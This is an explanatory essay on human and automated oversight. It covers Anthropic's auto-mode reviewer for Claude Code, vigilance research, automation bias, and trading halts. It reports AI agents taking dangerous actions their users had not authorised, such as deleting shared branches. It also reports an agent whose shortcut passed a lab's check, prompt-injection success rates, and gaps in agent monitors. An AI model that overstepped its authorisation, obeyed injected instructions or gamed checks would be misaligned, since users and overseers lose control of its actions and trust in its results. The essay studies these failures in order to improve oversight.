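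The reviewer is a Claude model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It must judge what a command would do and whether the user authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a project, and the agent started to delete them from the shared server. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on one computer.

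When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user decides. If the reviewer mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one, that action doesn't count towards either limit, so nobody is alerted, as in the last stage of the travel insurer's handover.

The second pass is there to reduce false alarms, and Anthropic accepted that the reviewer would miss more dangerous actions so that the agent would stop less often. In Anthropic's published tests on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' work, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that its user had not authorised, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the first pass alone to 17% with both.

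### The test with 1,053 people

To compare the reviewer with people, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

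The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who met the command early in a session caught about 17%, while those who had already answered fifty or more requests caught about 5%, a decline consistent with research on fatigue and automation bias. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session. It is unclear from the published account whether the dangerous request appeared at a random point, so part of the decline could come from hasty testers who got through more requests.

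Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a tired person to the automated reviewer would therefore have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

Suppose 10,000 actions come up for review. The result depends on how many are dangerous, which the experiment could not show because it planted a dangerous action in every session. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions taken by agents built on its models were irreversible, and many of these, such as sending a customer an email, are harmless. A rate of one dangerous action in a hundred is therefore probably too high, so the table also gives the result for one in a thousand. It uses both of the reviewer's measured catch rates, 89% from the experiment and 83% from the 52 real cases.

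| | If 100 of 10,000 are dangerous | If 10 of 10,000 are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Person catching 13.6% | 14 caught, 86 missed | 1 caught, 9 missed |
| Reviewer catching 89% | 89 caught, 11 missed | 9 caught, 1 missed |
| Reviewer catching 83% | 83 caught, 17 missed | 8 caught, 2 missed |
| Reviewer's false alarms, at 0.4% | 40 | 40 |

With 100 dangerous actions, about two thirds of the reviewer's blocks are correct. With ten, fewer than one in five are correct, even though the reviewer is no worse. Its false alarms still do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. The table has no false-alarm figure for people because the experiment didn't measure how often they refuse harmless commands. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 10,000 requests would need almost 28 hours.

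### How far the experiment can be trusted

The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for the artificial setting to fully explain. The testers may have been careless because they had nothing of their own to lose, but knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. The study is good evidence that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people who are used to clicking "approve".

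It can't show that auto mode is better than someone who reads each command carefully. In its March article, Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. It still advises users to check for themselves any agent action that affects important live systems.

The staged commands were also easier for the reviewer to catch, because they were plainly dangerous and had nothing to do with what the tester had asked for. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Attentive users have an advantage in these cases because they know what they meant, whereas the reviewer has to infer it from a few messages. The 17% miss rate is based on about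 nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. Its evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

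Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests. This illustrates a problem from the general argument about small steps, because it compared the new arrangement with the previous one after the previous one had already decayed. The question was fair for choosing a default in August, since few users were reviewing carefully. But one alternative was to ask people only about the actions that the reviewer flags. With the 89% catch rate in the first column of the table, that would mean about 129 questions instead of 10,000. People might read those more carefully, though the experiment didn't include this option.

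The published figures also cover only Claude Code. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but the users of those products are often not programmers, and a letter or a spreadsheet is usually harder to test than code.

### Outside tests and OpenAI's Auto-review

Two other organisations tested the reviewer for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks in the second round, so the improvement did not come only from memorising the first set.

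Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, a comparable mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

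Most of the difference was between the underlying models, so the results do not show that Anthropic has the better reviewer. With permission checks off, attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, and against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time. Auto-review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to stop. Anthropic says the results could change with a new version of Auto-review, which OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published them.

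OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic in at least one respect. Hall notes that OpenAI at one point excluded its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 from automatic approval as an extra precaution. Automated checks can have gaps in coverage. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported several in the system that one AI company used to monitor its internal agents.

### Mistakes that no permission check looks for

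Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether the work is right. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that tests coding agents on routine tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent all of them instead of calculating an average for each fly and then for the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's check, and the scientists found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. Nothing the agent did was dangerous, so a permission check would not have caught the error.

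Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent only if they understand it, can see what it is doing, have some control over it and can intervene in time. They think companies concentrate on intervention because a pause button or a confirmation request is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A user with a pause button would have had to follow all of this to know when to press it. Passi and Singh warn that users who have the authority to interrupt an agent but lack the capacity to do so become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely.

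Anthropic partly agrees. In the February study it advised lawmakers not to require human approval of every action, and argued that what matters is whether people can monitor agents and intervene. But its remedy was to remove most approval requests and have a model do the checking. Passi and Singh want agents to stop at deliberately chosen points so that people can inspect the work, and they want employers to provide the time and training for it.

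Neither Passi and Singh nor Anthropic has tested the other's remedy. Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows in detail how oversight fails, but doesn't measure how many mistakes their stopping points would catch. Anthropic counted only the dangerous actions that were caught. Users reject 39% of plans, which gives Passi and Singh some support because it suggests that people make real use of a stop at the planning stage.

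### Who can stop Claude Code now

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its access or require it to redo work. The user, the employer's administrator, the automated reviewer and Anthropic each hold part of this power over Claude Code.

Users have kept all their authority. They can interrupt the agent, return to approving actions by hand, or write rules that always block an action or make the agent ask first. They can also type an instruction such as "don't push", and the reviewer will enforce it, although Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen. But users can only interrupt an agent if they are there. In the February study, half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months.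 Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro leave agents running overnight in auto mode and review the finished work in the morning. If something goes wrong during the night, they find out only then, like the warehouse manager whose fault warning arrives by email the next day.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask what the user meant. In February, Anthropic had called such stops an important kind of oversight, after finding that on complex tasks Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

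An employer's administrator can turn off auto mode for the whole organisation, and can block certain actions in a way that employees cannot undo. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, turning off auto mode did not affect sessions that were already running, even if they were causing trouble. From that version on, a running session leaves auto mode when it receives the new setting.

The automated reviewer can interrupt an agent only by blocking single actions, and the agent keeps running. This limitation matters most when no user is present. In March, Anthropic said that the program would shut down an unattended run after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Under the later documentation, reaching either limit no longer stops the agent, although the blocked action still does not run.

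Anthropic has the most power of the four. It chooses the default, sets the limits of three and twenty, which users can't change, and revises the list of actions that the reviewer blocks. Over several months it added dozens of actions to that list, but it also began to let the agent send changes directly to a project's main branch, which the reviewer had previously blocked. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its own servers. The agents would keep running, but new sessions would start with manual approval, and users would again have to answer the requests that they used to approve 97% of the time.

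## Whether a person can step in before the harm is done

Most of the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment approved a dangerous command, though they could have refused any command. They had the authority to interrupt but lacked some part of the capacity to do so. Capacity has five conditions, and a person must meet all of them to stop the system in time.

Suppose a program adds chlorine to a small town's water at night while one operator watches it. A flow meter fails, and the program starts adding far too much. To stop the water before anyone drinks it, the operator needs:

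- information, such as a reading that shows the chlorine level rising
- time to act before the water reaches the first homes
- the skill to tell a real overdose from a faulty gauge, and to know which valve to close
- technical means, here a valve that shuts off the plant while the town draws on its water tower
- the willingness to shut down a plant at three in the morning when she may turn out to be wrong

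Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) hold in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene in AI systems only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. Liu and Xu (2025) describe human control in *Human-controllable AI* as informed choices made "within adequate timeframes".

### Adding up the minutes

Whether the time is adequate depends on a sum, which has to come out smaller than the time budget:

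*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to get permission + time to halt < time to serious harm*

At the waterworks, the overdosed water reaches the nearest homes 40 minutes after the reading starts to rise. The operator checks the reading every half hour, so on average she notices the rise after 15 minutes. She then needs 10 minutes to work out that the reading is real and 3 to decide what to do. The rules require the duty manager's permission, which takes 12 minutes to get by phone, and she needs another 5 to walk to the valve and close it. This adds up to 45 minutes, five minutes too long. She can still close the valve in time if the reading starts to rise no more than 10 minutes before she checks it, which happens about one time in three.

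The table shows what one change at a time would do. It assumes that the alarm and the automatic shut-off work.

| Change | What it shortens | Average total | Faults she stops in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45 minutes | 33% |
| A remote-controlled valve | Halting, from 5 minutes to 1 | 41 minutes | 47% |
| Regular drills | Understanding and deciding, from 13 minutes to 5 | 37 minutes | 60% |
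| Standing permission to close the valve | Getting permission, from 12 minutes to none | 33 minutes | 73% |
| An alarm on the chlorine level | Noticing, from 15 minutes to 1 | 31 minutes | 100% |
| An automatic shut-off | All five steps, to 1 minute in total | 1 minute | 100% |

Of these changes, the remote-controlled valve is the most like a better stop button, but it helps least. Standing permission to act can shorten the delay without any equipment, because the delay came from how the waterworks had assigned authority. People can also use up most of the available time working out what is wrong, as staff at the trading firm Knight Capital did in 2012 while a faulty program kept trading.

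If the town uses more water in summer and the flow doubles, the budget shrinks to 20 minutes. The alarm alone is then too slow, but the alarm and standing permission together cut the total to 19 minutes. A manager who relied on the remaining minute would be assuming that the operator never takes longer than usual to understand a reading.

Some failures leave too little time for anyone to step in. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that a failure that unfolds within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. When failures are somewhat slower, operators can gain time with responses they have practised enough to do without thinking.

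### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about automation in chemical plants and similar industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers of these systems tended to regard operators as unreliable and to automate as much of their work as possible. The operators kept whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually included watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks, and that a more advanced system may depend even more on its operator.

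Taking over requires a skill that fades without use. An experienced operator who wants to change the temperature of a process makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the temperature moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends it swinging around the target. Bainbridge argued that after years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. He also has to take over when something is already wrong with the plant and he needs more skill than usual. If a reading then looks odd, he cannot easily tell whether the plant or his own clumsy correction caused it.

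An operator who takes over in an emergency also starts without knowing what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to an emergency does not have that time, so the person who has been least involved takes longest to understand what is happening.

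Automation can also shorten the time a person has to step in. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If someone leaves a window open, for example, a thermostat keeps the house warm by running the boiler harder, and the temperature looks normal until the boiler reaches its limit. Little time remains by then, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

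Companies install computers that decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can, and then ask a person to check the decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the operator cannot follow the calculation as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Her argument holds when checking a decision means making it again, but it is too strong as a general rule because some results are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a person who could not solve a sudoku can confirm in a minute that a solution is right. An overseer may also have information that the computer lacks, such as what a user meant by a vague instruction.

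Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise automated plants still had the skills they had learned by running the plants by hand, but their successors would never learn them that way. Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and examples from industry, so its strength depends on experiments that test its claims.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

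During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the faint marks of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more marks as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out how long a shift should last.

In a test Mackworth reported in 1948, people watched a pointer that moved around a circle one small step every second. Twelve times in twenty minutes it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report this. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes sessions of one hour, two hours, and two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Detection dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but the people who had a break recovered completely.

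Shalev calls the drop drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written for designers of military systems, puts it at about 10 percent after half an hour, with a slower decline after that. The review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reproduces curves from three later experiments. Detection fell from about 85 percent of signals to about 75 percent in one laboratory, and from around 70 percent to slightly more than 50 percent in the other two. Even with the smallest of these declines, the watcher misses about 25 signals in a hundred instead of 15.

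Asking people to pay attention does little. Mackworth told some of his watchers to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft would enter a danger zone, but this made no difference. A telephone message encouraging them to try harder did sharply improve their performance, perhaps because the call itself interrupted the monotony. Telling people how well they were doing also helped.

Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines. Watchers may become less able to distinguish a signal from the background, or they may still see it but become less willing to report it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* favours the second explanation in many cases, since people learn during the session how rare signals are and come to doubt what they see. *The vigilance decrement* adds that some watchers probably look away or daydream for a while. The remedy depends on the cause, since rest should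 help a tired observer, but someone who has learned to expect no signals needs to see real ones more often.

Both findings are discouraging for people who review the output of a good machine. Watchers detect fewer signals when signals are rare, and Mackworth's came 36 times an hour, far more often than a reliable plant fails. They also do worse when harmless events are more frequent. The laboratory tasks were dull and had no consequences, so a reviewer who cares about the work may stay alert longer, although the airmen over the Bay of Biscay also cared about their work.

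### An aid that everyone knew could be wrong

Mackworth's watchers worked alone. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on what happens when a machine watches alongside a person. A report to NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

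The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
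| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid did better overall, gaining about eleven correct responses on ordinary events and losing about six on the twelve events that the aid got wrong. If a mistake on one of those twelve events had done more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the aid would have increased the total harm. Institutions usually keep a person in place because of rare mistakes like these, so an average score can make supervision look better than it is.

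Trusting the aid too much doesn't fully explain the result. The students underestimated its accuracy, thinking its instructions were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who said they had left responsibility for the gauges and the map to the aid made more mistakes. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" on similar grounds. They think it misrepresents the causes and leads organisations to prescribe training or new procedures that address only some of them.

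The participants were students working for course credit, not pilots, and their aid was a poor one that erred on twelve events in a hundred. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found the same kinds of error among experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. They explained much of it by attention. People neglect to check a machine mostly when they are also doing other work, as the students were with their joysticks.

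Mitchell and colleagues report such shortcuts among experienced developers, who treat an AI agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, which may mean that they check the plan carefully but hardly check the work.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Hospitals record the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so researchers can check whether doctors who have used the software get worse at finding adenomas without it.

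The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software came into routine use with those done in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). For every 1,000 patients, they found an adenoma in about 60 fewer.

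The design can't show that the software caused the fall, because nobody assigned doctors or patients at random and something else may have changed between the two periods. For example, if doctors used the software on the patients who seemed likeliest to have adenomas, the unaided examinations would have found fewer of them even if the doctors were just as skilled as before. Three months is also short enough for a seasonal change in patients to matter.

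A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI software, while they used it and after it was removed, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

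| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths with the software's help. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill once they stopped using it.

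The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also did not help the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have come to depend on it. When the researchers measured them, the Polish doctors still had the software for other examinations, while the Norwegians had returned to working without it.

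People who learn with AI from the start may turn out differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with such software had better results later, but they studied only six doctors. Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade is plausible, but these doctors still held the camera and looked for growths. A machine-minder in her sense no longer does the task at all and would probably lose more skill.

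### When more requests make people less safe

Asking a person to review more actions could let more of the dangerous ones through if the person's attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this for AI coding agents. In it, an AI model gives each proposed action a risk score, and every action above a chosen threshold goes to a human reviewer. The rest run without review. A dangerous action can get through if it scores below the threshold or if a tired reviewer approves it.

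Turan assumed that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of requests, *C*, and then gets worse by two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. For the *n*th request, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

*r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan ran the model on 125 actions he had labelled by hand.

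| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With any of these capacities, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two thirds. Turan says this follows from how he assumed people tire, and that only a study of real reviewers could confirm it. The laboratory research gives the assumption some support, since people detect less when they see more harmless events. The decline among Anthropic's testers does too, although they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, while Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything.

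The percentages should not guide anyone's settings, because Turan deliberately chose difficult cases. Of his 125 actions, 83 called for a person's approval or an outright block. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary use, so the best share of actions to review would be far smaller. His reviewer also never rests, although Mackworth's watchers recovered completely after half an hour's rest.

In this model, an extra request harms only the review of later requests. An organisation that can sort its cases, as the travel insurer could with a day's claims, can therefore put the riskiest first and add safe ones at the end without doing damage. A coding agent asks for approval as it works, so nobody can sort its requests in advance, and the way to protect the reviewer's attention is to have the agent ask less often about harmless actions.

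### Overruling a machine that is right

People also reject good decisions. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual control. She thought the operators had reasons, since their skill gave them status and confidence, and monitoring was dull but carried responsibility. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added work.

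Gaube and colleagues therefore include trusting a system that works in their account of good oversight. How much overruling is too much depends on how often the machine errs. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects ten of those, but also overrules 5% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds 49 new mistakes. There were 20 wrong decisions before the review and there are 59 after it. In general, a reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if:

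*machine's error rate × share of errors caught > machine's success rate × share of correct decisions overruled*

To correct more errors than they introduce, a reviewer who catches half of this program's errors must wrongly overrule fewer than about one correct decision in a hundred. If the program improves until it gets only two decisions in a thousand wrong, the limit falls to about one in a thousand. A reviewer who once reduced errors can therefore start adding to them as the program improves, even if the reviewer's own accuracy stays the same.

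Mistakes often differ in seriousness, which a simple count ignores. If the ten corrected errors would have killed patients and the 49 new ones each led to a second phone call, the reviewer is well worth having. At the waterworks, a false alarm means the town uses water from its tower for an hour, so the operator should stop the plant readily. Stopping a refinery that readily would be dangerous, because a needless shutdown carries its own risks.

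People may not agree on which interventions were right, either. Turan had an AI model play three imaginary reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label his 125 actions. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Real people might differ more or less, but an institution that wants to measure wrong overrides first has to decide whose judgement counts.

### What improves detection

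Teaching people about automation bias helps them avoid following wrong instructions from an automated aid. Skitka repeated her experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Students who had learned about the bias followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, and they have no such prompt when the aid misses an event.

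Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no measurable difference. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message or having a second person help watch. The finding about a second person should worry organisations that require two signatures. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as they did alone, apparently because each person made less effort.

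Limits on workload have better support. In Mackworth's experiment, a break completely restored detection, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents. But if reviewers alternate between half an hour of watching and half an hour of something else, each post needs twice as many people.

Explanations are more likely to help a person understand a mistake sooner than to notice it sooner. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. A person who already suspects a mistake can then trace where it happened. But an explanation takes time to read, and if nobody suspects a mistake, it may only make the output more convincing. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the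 presence of citations as signs of accuracy, and note that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

An alarm helps a person notice a fault sooner. Bainbridge thought people could not watch for rare faults without one, and she wanted "alarms on alarms" in case the first failed. But too many at once would confuse the operator, and alarms have the same gap as the travel insurer's exception rules.

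Drills can help people both notice a problem and act on it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports several experiments in which people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more than people who had practised with rare ones, even when signals were rare for both groups. Bainbridge recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if they could not. Because operators cannot rehearse faults that nobody has imagined, she wanted simulators to teach general ways of diagnosing faults.

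Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by planting errors in real work, which would also make signals more frequent. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. An institution can avoid some of this distrust by telling reviewers that a few cases are tests and revealing which ones straight afterwards. This also tells reviewers how well they are doing, and such feedback helped Mackworth's watchers.

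## Finance: stopping rules fixed in advance

Share prices can fall faster than anyone can find out why. Exchanges therefore decide in advance, while markets are calm, how far a price may drop before trading stops, and their computers apply the rule. The computers can interrupt trading without anyone having to notice the fall, understand it or ask permission. People still write the rule, but they no longer decide on the day whether to stop trading.

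### From a chairman's remark to fixed thresholds

On October 19, 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. No rule set out when the whole market should stop trading, so officials had to decide. David Ruder, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, told reporters that he might at some point want to discuss a very brief halt with the New York Stock Exchange. News services reported the remark early in the afternoon, which gave anyone who believed it a reason to sell before trading stopped. The SEC denied that it was discussing a halt, but prices kept falling, though nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the remark.

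A presidential task force then recommended trading halts with terms set in advance, and the exchanges introduced them in 1988. The exchanges have revised the thresholds several times, and the current ones date from 2013. Other rules cover individual stocks, exchanges and firms.

| Mechanism | What sets it off | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt, first two levels | The S&P 500 index is 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, before 3:25 p.m. | All US share trading | 15 minutes |
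| US market-wide halt, third level | The index is 20% down, at any time of day | All US share trading | The rest of the day |
| US price band | One stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | That stock, on every exchange | At least 5 minutes |
| Exchange pause | A sudden move on one exchange, or orders that would cause one | One product on that exchange | Seconds or minutes |
| EU kill function | The trading firm uses it | The firm's own unfilled orders | Until the firm sends new ones |

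For most large companies, the price bands lie 5% above and below the stock's average price over the past five minutes, so a stock that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If it is stuck at $95 for 15 seconds, trading pauses, and the exchange collects orders and reopens the stock at a single price. Because the bands move with the average, a stock that loses 20% slowly over a day may never touch them. The rule is meant to catch sudden moves and leave slower ones to buyers and sellers.

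Article 12 of the EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every exchange they use. They must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. Other articles require alerts within five seconds of a problem. Compliance staff must either have the kill function themselves or be able at all times to reach someone who does. The rules give firms a way to cancel orders and some of the information needed to decide when, but someone at the firm usually has to make that decision. The kill function also cannot reverse a trade that has already gone through.

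For a market-wide halt, the computer only has to check whether the index has fallen 7%. The cause can be a war, a rumour or a broken program. But before using a kill function, someone has to suspect that the firm's own trading is at fault, and working that out takes time.

### Five seconds on May 6, 2010

By mid-afternoon on May 6, 2010, US share prices had already fallen on worries about European debt. They then dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed this "flash crash" in a joint staff report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

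At 2:32 p.m. a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The firm's staff knew these settings and had the authority and the means to cancel the order. But the program used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, and much of that volume was high-speed firms passing contracts to one another. In one 14-second period, those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

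Those firms could see that buyers were disappearing, but they were allowed to stop only their own trading. Many did, which left even fewer buyers. The SEC had the legal power to suspend trading but could not have used it sensibly within minutes, since the two regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. They were following a rule the exchange had written for cases where one automatic sale would set off the next and carry the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, although the investment firm's program kept selling until about 2:51.

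The five-second pause was too short for most people to act, but long enough for programs to send new buy orders. According to the joint report, the pause eased the pressure to sell. That is plausible, though nobody knows what the price would have done without it. Individual shares had no common pause, and many kept collapsing after the futures had started to recover. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices shortly before, some at a cent or less, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders could go to other exchanges that had not, so the price bands introduced afterwards apply on all exchanges.

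The market-wide halt was not triggered, because the market fell about 9% and the first threshold was then 10%. Even a slightly deeper fall would not have stopped trading. The big sale started at 2:32, and *Harmonized circuit breakers*, a review of the evidence for the UK government, summarises the rules as causing no halt for a 10% fall after 2:30.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, with placing, on that day and others, large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The joint report had not mentioned him. People still dispute how much he mattered, but the five-second pause did not require anyone to settle that first.

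### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US broker, used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, the old function no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders.

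On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital's automated order router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks before the firm stopped it, about 45 minutes after the market opened.

| Moment | Who knew | Who was entitled to act | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m.: 97 automatic emails mention an error in the router | Nobody, because staff did not usually read these emails as they arrived | Knight's managers and technology staff | The technology staff, had they read an email and traced the fault |
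| From 9:30: the router floods the market with orders | Staff, who could see trouble but not its source | Knight's managers | Anyone able to disconnect the router |
| Later: staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers | The technology staff, who had the wrong explanation | The technology staff, to whom Knight had left the problem | The same people, but their repair woke the old function on the other seven servers too |

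Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. The firm had earned about $115 million in all of 2011. If losing a year's profit counts as serious harm, then at the average rate the time budget was about 11 minutes from the opening, and the losses continued for four times as long. The true budget may have been a little longer, because the failed repair probably made Knight lose money faster in the later minutes.

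But the first detectable sign of trouble was an email at 8:01, well before 9:30. Knight had about 100 minutes from then, which was plenty of time to respond, though for most of it the firm didn't know anything was wrong. If the emails had been sent as alarms, a technician might have found the missed server before any wrong orders went out.

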